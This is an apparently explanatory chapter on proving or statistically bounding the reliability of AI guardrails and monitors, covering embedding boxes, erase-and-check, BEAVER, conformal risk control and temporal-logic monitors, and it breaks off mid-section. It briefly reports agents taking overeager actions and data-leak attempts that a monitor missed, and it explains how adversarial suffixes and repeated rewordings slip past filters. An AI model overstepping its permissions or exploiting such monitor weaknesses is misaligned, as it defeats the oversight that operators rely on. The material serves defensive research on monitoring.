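A guardrail classifier is a learned monitor that reads a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks text it classifies as harmful. It typically scores each text from 0 to 1 and blocks those above a threshold. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does a similar job for commands. Developers mostly test guardrails by attacking them, a method the Anderson panel considered no substitute for complete analysis.

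The ACAS Xu proofs covered every input in a region, such as all distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. The natural equivalent for a guardrail would be a proof that it blocks a harmful text and every text close to it, but nobody has a good definition of "close" for text.

### Why text lacks usable neighbourhoods

Distances of 1,500 and 1,501 feet describe almost the same situation, and every number in between is also a possible distance. Text has neither property, because one small edit can reverse a meaning and no sentence lies halfway between "send the money" and "keep the money". Deleting "not" from "do not read the password out to callers" turns a security rule into an instruction to leak the password. Two requests for the same harmful thing may also have no words in common. The texts within a few edits of a harmful one therefore include many harmless ones and leave out most of the harmful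 ones. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) say that defining a workable and meaningful neighbourhood for text is an open problem.

Neural networks turn text into lists of numbers called embeddings, so researchers can draw regions around these embeddings. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) found that such regions usually contain very few points that correspond to real sentences. Shrinking a region makes a proof easier but leaves even fewer new sentences inside it. They got better results by drawing each region around a sentence and its paraphrases.

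A verified region can also contain sentences that don't have the intended meaning. Casadio and colleagues consider a classifier that detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. One such question is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about talking to a machine. If both sentences are in the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier gives them the same label, which is wrong for the second.

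Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, proves robustness to small shifts in the embeddings for a simple classifier that reads one word or word fragment at a time and keeps a running memory. Suppose the memory is a single number, and at each step the classifier multiplies it by *a* and adds the new input. If an attacker can shift each input by up to δ, the memory can move by up to

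δ(1 + *a* + *a*² + …)

With *a* = 0.9, this never exceeds 10δ, however long the text is. With *a* = 1.1, it reaches about 138,000δ after 100 steps, which is too large for a useful guarantee. Thapliyal trained the classifier to keep its memory in the first case, which raised the share of toxic-comment data covered by a proof from 41% to 59%. The theorem covers only this linear toy model, and somebody still has to work out which changes of wording correspond to a shift of δ.

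### Too many texts to try

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token texts is

(10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

A computer that tried a billion texts per second would need 10⁹¹ seconds to try every 20-token text, and most prompts are longer.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) state in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that if a verifier can only submit inputs and look at the answers, the number of queries it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs, however cleverly it chooses its texts. Suppose a verifier declares a guardrail correct after trying every text except one. A second guardrail could behave identically on all the others but let that one harmful text through. The verifier would get the same answers from both and wrongly declare the second one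 correct, so a verifier that is never wrong has to try every text.

This argument assumes that the verifier knows nothing about how the guardrail is built. The tools that verified ACAS Xu used the network's weights, which let them check infinitely many inputs at once. Knowing how a text filter works can be just as useful.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that exploits this. Attackers had found that adding a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request could make a model comply. The filter, called erase-and-check, runs an ordinary guardrail on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed 20. It blocks the prompt if the guardrail flags any of these versions. If the guardrail flags the original request and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens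 at the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter must block the attack. With the vocabulary above, 21 runs of the guardrail cover more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions.

Kumar and colleagues report that their filter "certifiably detects" 92% of harmful prompts when the guardrail is the language model Llama 2. The 92% is the share of harmful prompts that Llama 2 flagged when nobody was attacking it. The proof extends this measured rate to prompts with added tokens, but gives no guarantee if the attacker rewords the request. Filtering also takes much more computation if the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, because the number of versions to check grows exponentially with the number of added tokens.

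### An exact certificate for the last layer

Kezins and colleagues tried to prove something about harmful text in general. They studied guardrails that work in two stages. The first contains nearly all of the network and turns a text into a list of *d* numbers, *x*. The second, called the head, computes

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d *x*_d + *b*

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

and the guardrail blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Existing tools give bounds that are too loose to be useful on a deep transformer, so the team left the first stage alone and analysed only the head:

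1. Run 10,000 texts that people have labelled harmful through the first stage, and record the resulting 10,000 points.
2. Draw a box around the points, with its sides turned to fit them tightly. This box serves as the definition of the harmful region.
3. Compute the lowest score that the head gives to any point in the box.
4. If that score is above τ, the head blocks every point in the box, including points that no known text produces.

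Step 3 takes a single formula. If coordinate *i* of the box runs from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ, the lowest possible *z* is

*z*_min = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*

Each coordinate appears in only one term, so each term can be minimized separately. A term is smallest at the coordinate's lower limit if its weight is positive and at the upper limit if the weight is negative. The score rises with *z*, so the lowest *z* gives the lowest score. Interval bounds were too loose for the two-neuron network because *x* appeared twice, but here they are exact.

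For example, let *z* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and τ = 0.5, so the head blocks a point whenever *z* is positive. Suppose three harmful texts map to (0.2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 0.5).

| Point | *z* | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.60 | block |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | block |
| (3, 0.5) | 5.5 | 0.996 | block |
| (0.2, 1), worst corner of the box | −0.6 | 0.35 | allow |

The head blocks all three texts, but the certificate fails because of a corner of the box that contains no known text. Without the first text, the box would run from 1 to 3 and from 0.5 to 1. Its worst corner would be (1, 1), with a score of 0.73, and the certificate would hold for the whole box.

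### Three guardrails, no certificate

The team trained three guardrails, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on toxic statements about groups of people. They did not test any guardrail that a company has deployed. The second column below gives results on 100 harmful test texts, and the third refers to the 10,000 texts that defined the box.

| Guardrail (threshold) | Test texts caught | Lowest score among the 10,000 | Box certificate | Estimated share blocked |
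|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (0.48) | 86% | 0.070 | fails | 55% |
| GPT-2 (0.37) | 85% | 0.002 | fails | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.80) | 100% | 0.003 | fails | 80% |

Every certificate failed, even when the team replaced the single box with several smaller ones around clusters of points. The certificates also failed when the team lowered the thresholds for BERT and GPT-2. At those thresholds, both models caught all 100 harmful test texts, but BERT flagged 59% of the harmless ones and GPT-2 flagged 83%.

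Each guardrail scored some of the 10,000 harmful texts far below its threshold, so unlike in the small example, the failures did not come only from empty corners of the box. A box drawn around all 10,000 points must fail if the guardrail misses even one of them. Running the guardrails on those texts would have revealed the misses without any geometry. The method would add something to ordinary testing if a guardrail caught all 10,000, because a certificate would then also cover points that nobody had tested.

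The last column comes from a weaker, probabilistic method. The team fitted Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the points and calculated what share of each distribution the head would block. The calculation is sound for the fitted distributions, but the texts may not follow them. At BERT's lower threshold of 0.13, the method puts the blocked share at 100%, although one of the known harmful texts scores 0.070.

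### Does harmful text land in the box?

A theorem that a guardrail blocks all harmful text would follow from two statements:

(1) Every harmful text lands in region *R*.

(2) The head blocks every point in *R*.

The worst-corner formula settles (2) for any box. Nobody has proved (1), and nobody can yet state it exactly, because "harmful text", like "helps a fraud", has no formal definition. Proving (1) would also require bounds on the first stage, the part of the network that the team left out.

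They could measure how often (1) holds. They drew a box from 9,900 harmful texts and checked whether 100 others landed inside. For GPT-2, 83% did, but for Llama-3.1-8B only 23% did. Splitting the Llama box into clusters raised this to at most 28%. Even if Llama's box had passed, the certificate would have left out about three quarters of new toxic texts from the same dataset. Other kinds of harm, such as instructions for self-harm, were not in the data and would have no certificate.

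Much of Llama's low figure may come simply from its number of coordinates, though Kezins and colleagues attribute it to the larger model spreading harmful texts over a wide area. A new text falls outside the box if it sets a record high or low in any coordinate. With 9,900 earlier texts, the chance of that is 2 in 9,901 per coordinate, but Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 coordinates. If they were independent, only about 44% of new texts would land inside. The standard GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, and the same calculation gives 86%, close to the measured 83%. Boxes of this kind therefore work poorly for large models, even when new texts resemble the old ones.

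Harmful texts tend to produce recognisable internal states in a language model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small classifiers on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and obtained F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. (F1 falls when a classifier misses harm and when it raises false alarms.) These scores are good evidence for using such classifiers, but (1) is a claim about every case, which a benchmark can't establish. The classifiers also have to be tested again whenever the model changes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) warns that minimal updates to a model can silently break toxicity detectors built on its embeddings.

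### BEAVER: bounds on the answers to one prompt

Another approach is to fix the prompt and examine every answer the model might give. BEAVER, a method by Wadhwa and colleagues, requires a prompt, a language model whose probabilities it can read, and a test that passes or fails each finished answer. The test can be a list of forbidden strings or a guardrail classifier, as long as it always gives the same result for the same answer.

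A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product along the way. One could in principle add up the probabilities of all the answers that pass. There are far too many answers for that, but a small number of them often carry most of the probability. BEAVER therefore works through them from the most likely down:

1. Start with an empty answer, which has probability 1. The probability of passing lies somewhere between 0 and 1.
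2. Pick the most probable answer, finished or unfinished, that is still unresolved.
3. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of each possible next token, and put the extended answers on the list.
4. If it is finished, run the test. If the answer passes, add its probability to the lower bound. If it fails, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
5. Stop when every unresolved answer is less probable than a chosen tolerance.

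The true probability always lies between the two bounds, because they correspond to the extreme cases in which all the unresolved answers pass or all of them fail. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other search order reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model.

In the toy example, a user asks for a command that lists all files, and the test rejects any answer that contains "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the name of the password file. The tolerance is 0.08.

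| Steps | What BEAVER does | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | extends the empty answer, "ls" and "ls -la" | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | finished answer "ls -la" (0.30) passes | 0.30 | 1 |
| 5 | finished answer "ls" (0.18) passes | 0.48 | 1 |
| 6–9 | extends "echo", "rm", "echo ~" and "rm -rf" | 0.48 | 1 |
| 10 | finished answer "echo ~" (0.10) passes | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11 | extends "rm -rf /home" | 0.58 | 1 |
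| 12 | finished answer "rm -rf /home" (0.09) fails | 0.58 | 0.91 |

After eight runs of the model, the probability of a passing answer is certain to lie between 0.58 and 0.91. This test is a safety property, because nothing written after "rm" can undo the violation. BEAVER could therefore count an answer as failing as soon as "rm" or "chmod" appears, which would save three runs and lower the upper bound to 0.83.

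The real experiments used five models and 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt included instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" if the upper bound is below 0.9, and "safe" if the lower bound is at least 0.9. For toxicity, where the test was a classifier called Detoxify, the results were:

| Model | Proved risky | Proved safe | Undecided |
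|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. For comparison, the team drew random answers from each model and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones, which also gives guaranteed bounds. BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky on this task with less than a quarter of the model runs, because random sampling keeps repeating answers. On a task about insecure code, it proved only 1.2 times as many. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed bound in one direction only, so its method can prove a prompt unsafe but never safe.

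BEAVER's guarantees are real, but each covers only a single prompt and answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens, depending on the task. Making the tolerance ten times smaller takes five to seven times as many runs. If Detoxify fails to recognise an insult, BEAVER counts the insult as a passing answer.

The same method could be applied to a monitor. If a language model gives a one-token verdict, a single run yields the exact probability that it will block a given action. A reasoning monitor usually writes far more than 32 tokens before its verdict, so BEAVER could bound the verdict only for one given piece of reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with two reasoning models that wrote code. Among cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security test, BEAVER proved the final answer risky in 22% for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped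 before the insecure line, so the models had not necessarily switched from secure to insecure code. A reader who checked only the reasoning would still have missed the problem.

### A bound that holds for every prompt

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that holds for every prompt, including adversarial ones. In its example, a user tries to get advice on tax fraud from a health chatbot. The operator trains a separate, small "guide" model only on text about health. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so the prompt can't manipulate it.

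The main model proposes an answer *y* of *N* tokens to a prompt *x*. The filter accepts the answer only if

L(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · G(*y*)

where L is the probability that the main model gives the answer, G is the probability that the guide gives it, and *k* sets how strict the filter is. If the filter rejects the answer, the main model tries again, up to *T* times in total. On each try, the chance that *y* comes out is either zero, because the filter rejects it, or at most 2^(*kN*) · G(*y*). Over *T* tries, the chance is therefore at most

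2^(*kN*) · *T* · G(*y*)

This bound does not depend on the prompt *x*. Suppose *k* = 3, the filter allows one try, and the guide gives each token of a 50-token fraud plan a probability of 0.01. The chance of that exact plan is then at most 0.08⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁵.

But an attacker doesn't need that exact plan. With only 16 suitable choices for each token, there would be about 10⁶⁰ versions. If the same bound applied to each, the bounds would add up to more than 1 and guarantee nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute the sum over all forbidden answers, so they check the bound on a finite set of examples. They also replace "harmful" with "unlike the guide's training text", so dangerous medical advice written in the style of ordinary medical advice could pass.

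### A limit on external filters

For some models, no reliable and efficient external filter exists. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this, assuming that there are cryptographic puzzles that take at least a set amount of computing time to solve. The model is built for the proof, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. For filters on prompts, the theorem also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model. For filters on answers, it holds even if the filter is slower than the model, but the definition of harm is also constructed for the proof. The theorem rules out an efficient filter that works for every possible model, but leaves open whether a particular filter works for a particular model.

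## CRC Monitor: statistical guarantees in place of proof

Researchers test a monitor by running it on labelled cases and counting its misses. Statistical methods can turn these counts into guarantees, which are weaker than a proof but need no formal definition of harm. CRC Monitor, which researchers at three universities presented in July 2026, applies one of these methods to monitors that check a language model's output as the model generates it.

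### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a monitor misses a share *p* of all violations. If we test it on *n* independent violations, the chance that it catches every one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The standard 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Violations tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
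|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 344 | 0.87% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many cases. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs, but the second row doesn't strictly apply to this result because Tether's developers had refined the policy on the same benchmarks.

When a monitor misses some cases, the same reasoning gives an interval for its true miss rate. The launch version of auto mode missed about nine of Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions. Nine or more misses would have only about a 2.5% chance if the true rate were 8%, and nine or fewer would have about the same chance if it were 30%, so the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. Auto mode also missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, which gives an interval of about 4% to 7%.

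### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

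Developers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. The trend implied that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion the same year. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it survives another *t* hours is

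*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

For *t* = *t*₀ this is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give only even odds of another thousand. Higher confidence requires evidence other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but judged that no such problems existed yet. The seL4 kernel is a good candidate for one today.

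A monitor for AI agents is easier to test than a flight computer in one respect, because a data centre can run it on many cases at once. But Butler and Finelli note that somebody must also check whether each answer was correct. If a person needs one minute to label a case, three million cases take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The labels would also have to be almost perfect, because if the monitor missed only one case in a million, a few wrong labels per million would outnumber the real misses. An AI could label the cases faster, but then its own error rate would need testing.

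A second monitor helps less than one might expect because the two tend to err on the same cases. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each monitor misses 1 violation in 1,000, and all the misses fall in a hard 1% of violations, where each monitor misses 1 in 10. Then 1 violation in 10,000 gets past both monitors, 100 times as many as if their errors were independent.

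### How CRC Monitor sets its threshold

A few hundred or thousand labelled cases can be enough for a less ambitious target, such as missing at most 5% of violations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose a monitor's threshold to meet such a target.

As the language model writes, a second model called the verifier gives each step a safety score *s*. A step can be a token, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where *s* is below a threshold λ, and the operator can stop the output. With λ = 0.3, for example, scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 trigger an alarm at the third step. The monitor misses an unsafe output only if every step scores at least λ.

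Raising λ catches more unsafe outputs but also causes more false alarms. To limit the miss rate, the operator collects *n* unsafe outputs, called the calibration set, and computes the share R(λ) that the monitor would miss at each possible threshold. The rule is to take the smallest λ for which

(*n*/(*n* + 1)) · R(λ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the target. If the monitor misses *k* of the *n* cases, the left side equals (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). In effect, the rule adds one imaginary case and counts it as a miss. With 999 unsafe cases and a target of 5%, (*k* + 1)/1,000 may not exceed 0.05, so the rule allows at most 49 misses.

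The rule comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). The proof for this example assumes that no two outputs have the same lowest score. We add a new unsafe output to the 999 and rank all 1,000 by lowest score, starting with the highest. The threshold sits just above the 50th highest score in the calibration set, so the new output escapes only if it ranks in the top 50. If it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so its chance of escaping is 50/1,000, or 5%.

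This argument does not depend on how the verifier works, so the verifier can be arbitrarily large and opaque. The argument holds as long as the 1,000 cases are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

The method is still subject to the limit identified in 1993, that stricter targets require far more test cases. Even if the monitor misses none of the *n* unsafe cases, the rule requires 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε. A target of 5% therefore requires at least 19 unsafe cases, and a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

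A guaranteed miss rate doesn't by itself make a monitor useful. A verifier that gave random scores could meet the 5% target, but only by raising an alarm on about 95% of all outputs, including safe ones. An operator can instead apply the same rule to safe outputs to limit false alarms, but then has to accept whatever miss rate results.

### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over both possible calibration sets and new cases. Another team that collected its own 999 cases would get a slightly different threshold. If the cases are independent, the true miss rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets, and is above 5% for nearly half of all sets. A measured rate above the target therefore does not contradict the guarantee, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains for a related method.

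Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stronger guarantee, in which the miss rate stays within the target for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets. This requires a more cautious threshold. For the guarantee to hold for 95% of calibration sets, an exact binomial calculation allows 38 misses among the 999 cases instead of 49, and their formula is slightly stricter.

Neither version's guarantee covers an individual case or a particular kind of case. If tax frauds make up 5% of the unsafe cases, a monitor can miss them all and still meet a 5% target, as long as it catches all the other unsafe cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses this by calibrating a separate threshold for each group, which requires enough labelled cases in every group.

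The meaning of a false alarm limit also depends on what counts as a single case. CRC Monitor counts a whole output as one case, so its limit already allows for the many steps at which it could raise an alarm. But an agent may produce several outputs during one task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a monitor with ten independent chances to raise a false alarm during a harmless task, at 5% each, will interrupt 40% of such tasks.

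The labels replace the missing specification, so people have to decide which calibration cases are frauds but don't have to define fraud. If the labellers systematically overlook one kind of fraud, it never enters the unsafe calibration set, and the guarantee does not cover it.

### How it performed

Schirmer and colleagues tested CRC Monitor on mathematical solutions, where "unsafe" meant the final answer was wrong, and on two collections of harmful and harmless text. The solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and from Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The researchers mainly limited false alarms in these experiments.

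They compared it with a more elaborate monitor from *E-valuator* (2025), which uses the whole history of scores. At each step, e-valuator estimates how much more likely that history would be in a failed output than in a successful one. To limit false alarms to 5%, it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 20. The true ratio averages 1 at every step in successful outputs, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 20 in at most one successful output in 20. But e-valuator has to estimate the ratio from data, and the theorem applies only to the true ratio. One version of e-valuator exceeded its limit on Mistral's solutions when the limit was 5% or 10%, while CRC Monitor kept to its limits on average.

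*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives approximate results for a false alarm limit of 20%. Each cell lists CRC Monitor's result first and e-valuator's second.

| Outputs | Unsafe outputs caught | Average progress through the output at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 80%, 80% | 35%, 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, mathematics | 75%, 76% | 40%, 49% |
| FineHarm (harmful answers) | 99.5%, 99.5% | 14%, 14% |
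| Anthropic Red Teaming (conversations) | 32%, 54% | 26%, 55% |

The single threshold did about as well as e-valuator on three of the four sets. On the fourth, CRC Monitor caught only 32% of the harmful conversations. Random alarms on 20% of conversations would have caught 20% of the harmful ones, so this is a poor result even though the false alarm guarantee held. CRC Monitor raised its alarms there much earlier on average than e-valuator. But each monitor's average includes only the conversations it caught, and those CRC Monitor caught may have been more blatant.

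Much of the difference in results between the two harm datasets probably comes from the verifier. The FineHarm experiments used a model trained on similar data to detect harm token by token, while the red-teaming experiments used the general-purpose Llama Guard. Another experiment replaced the mathematics verifier with the writing model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the monitors then caught around 50% of Mistral's wrong solutions, down from over 90%.

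When the team limited misses instead of false alarms, the miss rate stayed at the chosen level on the mathematics problems. The false alarm rate was high when the limit on misses was strict, and higher for Claude than for Mistral.

### When new cases differ from old ones

For CRC Monitor, Wing's description of the data, D, has an exact form: the new case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of the frauds it was calibrated for, and then a new kind appears that makes up 20% of all frauds and always gets through. The miss rate rises to

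0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* proves that after any such change, the new rate is at most the old target plus the total variation distance between the two populations. That distance is the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any one event. Here it is 0.2, so the limit is 25%. An operator can't compute this limit in advance, because the distance depends on cases that have not arrived yet.

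A threshold applied to new data can miss its target error rate by a little or a lot. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) set a threshold on each of two sets of mathematics problems and tested it on the other set. The error rate was 5.1% in one direction, close to the target, but far off in the other. A new language model, a new verifier or new labelling instructions can also make the new data differ from the data used to set the threshold. Gao tested monitors that read a model's internal activations, and thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

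The guarantee is reliable when the calibration data match the test data. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), where both came from the same source, fewer than 1% of the set-ups that the method certified missed their target.

The most reliable repair is to label new cases and calibrate again, which restores the guarantee for the new population. Adaptive conformal inference makes a similar adjustment continuously, becoming more cautious after each error and less cautious after each success. It therefore works only if someone keeps checking which verdicts were wrong.

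If new labels are scarce, an operator can reweight the old ones. For example, if invoice frauds are now twice as common, each one in the calibration set counts double. Reweighting can't help with kinds of fraud missing from the set. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) also found that the weights are hard to estimate for text. The estimates failed for three of four safety classifiers without any visible error. When each text's embedding was first compressed to 32 numbers, the share of cases that the guarantee covered rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and by 20.5 for another classifier, ShieldGemma. Leong measured this only for changes over time.

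The operator may at least be able to notice a change. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) used a classifier that returns every label it cannot rule out. It should rarely rule out all of them on data like the calibration set, but after a severe change it did so for at least 96% of inputs, a clear warning that requires no new labels. Leong compared the distribution of recent scores with that of earlier ones and detected 86.8% of changes, after about 40 cases on average. However, most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the test doesn't measure how often the method detects a drop in a classifier's accuracy.

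In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) use betting to test directly whether a system exceeds its error limit. An imaginary gambler starts with one coin and repeatedly bets that the system is exceeding its limit. If the system is within the limit, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 coins, so reaching 20 is good evidence of a violation.

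An opponent who adapts is harder to handle than a population that drifts. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden message has an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor. The chance that at least one gets through is over 50% after 14 attempts and 95% after 59. Once a wording succeeds, the opponent can keep sending it, and the monitor may miss it every time, even though its miss rate on cases like the calibration set is still 5%. The opponent can also choose wordings with ordinary scores, which a test for unusual scores would not detect.

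Exchangeability also fails when the model keeps changing. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) seek an error limit that holds at every moment of a single deployment while the model is still being updated. Their model is trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. A fraud monitor gets no such feedback on the messages it allows unless somebody reviews them or a victim complains.

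### Searching for rare harms

A clean sample can't show whether an event never happens or happens once in ten million tries. Nazeri and colleagues therefore search for rare harmful answers directly. They fix one prompt, a language model and a test for harm, then ask how likely a harmful answer is.

Ordinary sampling gives a wide range for the probability of a harmful answer. If none of *n* sampled answers is harmful, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). The formula uses 0.025 because the interval splits its 5% error equally between its two ends. In one experiment, a budget of 1,000 tokens gave an upper bound of 26%, which corresponds to about 12 answers.

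Like BEAVER, their method works through the tree of possible answers, but it looks for harmful ones first:

1. Average the model's internal states over 64 harmful answers and over 64 harmless ones. The difference between the averages is a direction associated with harm.
2. Among the unfinished answers, pick the one that best combines a high probability with internal states that point in this direction.
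3. Extend it with each of the *K* most probable next tokens.
4. If an extended answer fails the test, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it. Otherwise, keep it for later.

The running total is a lower bound on the probability of harm because it includes only the harmful answers found so far. A poorly chosen direction makes the search less efficient but can't make the bound wrong. The bound is certain, unlike a sampling interval, which holds with 95% confidence.

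These results are for *K* = 10 and 1,000 generated tokens.

| Model and request | Temperature | 95% interval from sampling | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 1.0 | 0 to 26.4% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ingredients for a bomb | 0.8 | 0 to 4.9% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, how to rob a bank | 0.4 | 0 to 10.0% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, methods of robbing a bank | 1.0 | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

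In the first three rows, sampling found no harmful answers, but the search proved that some exist. If users sent the bomb request ten million times, the model would give at least six harmful answers on average. But the bound from the search can also be far below the true rate. In the last row, 8.6% of the sampled answers were harmful, while the proved lower bound is only about four in a billion. The harm was probably spread over a great many answers, and the search reached only a few of them.

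Most of the tests for harm searched answers for words on a list. In one experiment, any answer that named one of three common network tools counted as harmful, even if the answer included a warning that hacking is illegal.

The large gap between the proved lower bound and the upper end of the interval matters more for safety. Showing that harm is rare requires a low upper bound, which here still comes from sampling. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3.7 million answers to the same prompt, none of them harmful. If the search were applied to a reasoning monitor, it could prove that the monitor sometimes allows a particular forbidden action, but not that this is rare.

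## Temporal-logic monitors with a learned reader: proving one part of the system

The statistical guarantees for CRC Monitor treat the monitor as one opaque unit. For rules about the order of events, engineers can instead split the monitor into two parts and prove one part correct. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents such a monitor, called TRAC. A language model reads each step of an agent's work and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as "is this a payment?" A short deterministic program then applies the rule to these answers, which are called labels. The language model does the same job as Tether's translation layer, but it reads text instead of system calls.

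### One rule over five steps

TRAC's rules are in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬).

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □*p* | *p* holds now and at every later step |
| ◇*p* | *p* holds now or at some later step |
| ○*p* | *p* holds at the next step |
| *p* U *q* | *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every step before that |

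The file rule, for example, is □(read → □¬send). The rule "no payment until approval has been given" is

R = (¬pay U approve) ∨ □¬pay

The second half is needed because U requires the approval to arrive eventually, but a company that never approves an invoice and never pays it has not broken the rule.

TRAC checks a rule by progression, which means that after each step it rewrites the rule into whatever remains to be satisfied. For R, the rewriting follows from the fact that R holds now exactly when

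approve ∨ (¬pay ∧ ○R)

An approval therefore turns R into "true", a payment without one turns it into "false", and any other step leaves R as it was. Suppose an assistant handles a supplier's invoice:

| Step | What happens | pay | approve | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice arrives | no | no | R | undecided |
| 2 | The assistant asks the manager to approve it | no | no | R | undecided |
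| 3 | The manager replies that the amount looks right but the account needs checking | no | no | R | undecided |
| 4 | The assistant pays | yes | no | false | violated |
| 5 | The manager approves | no | yes | false | violated |

If the manager had approved at step 3, R would have become "true" and the payment would have been fine. Every later payment would have been fine too, because R requires only one approval. A company that wants a separate approval for each payment needs a different formula.

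TRAC reports a violation only when no continuation could repair it. It can therefore never report a violation of "every invoice is eventually paid" (□(invoice → ◇pay)), which is not a safety property.

### What the theorem covers

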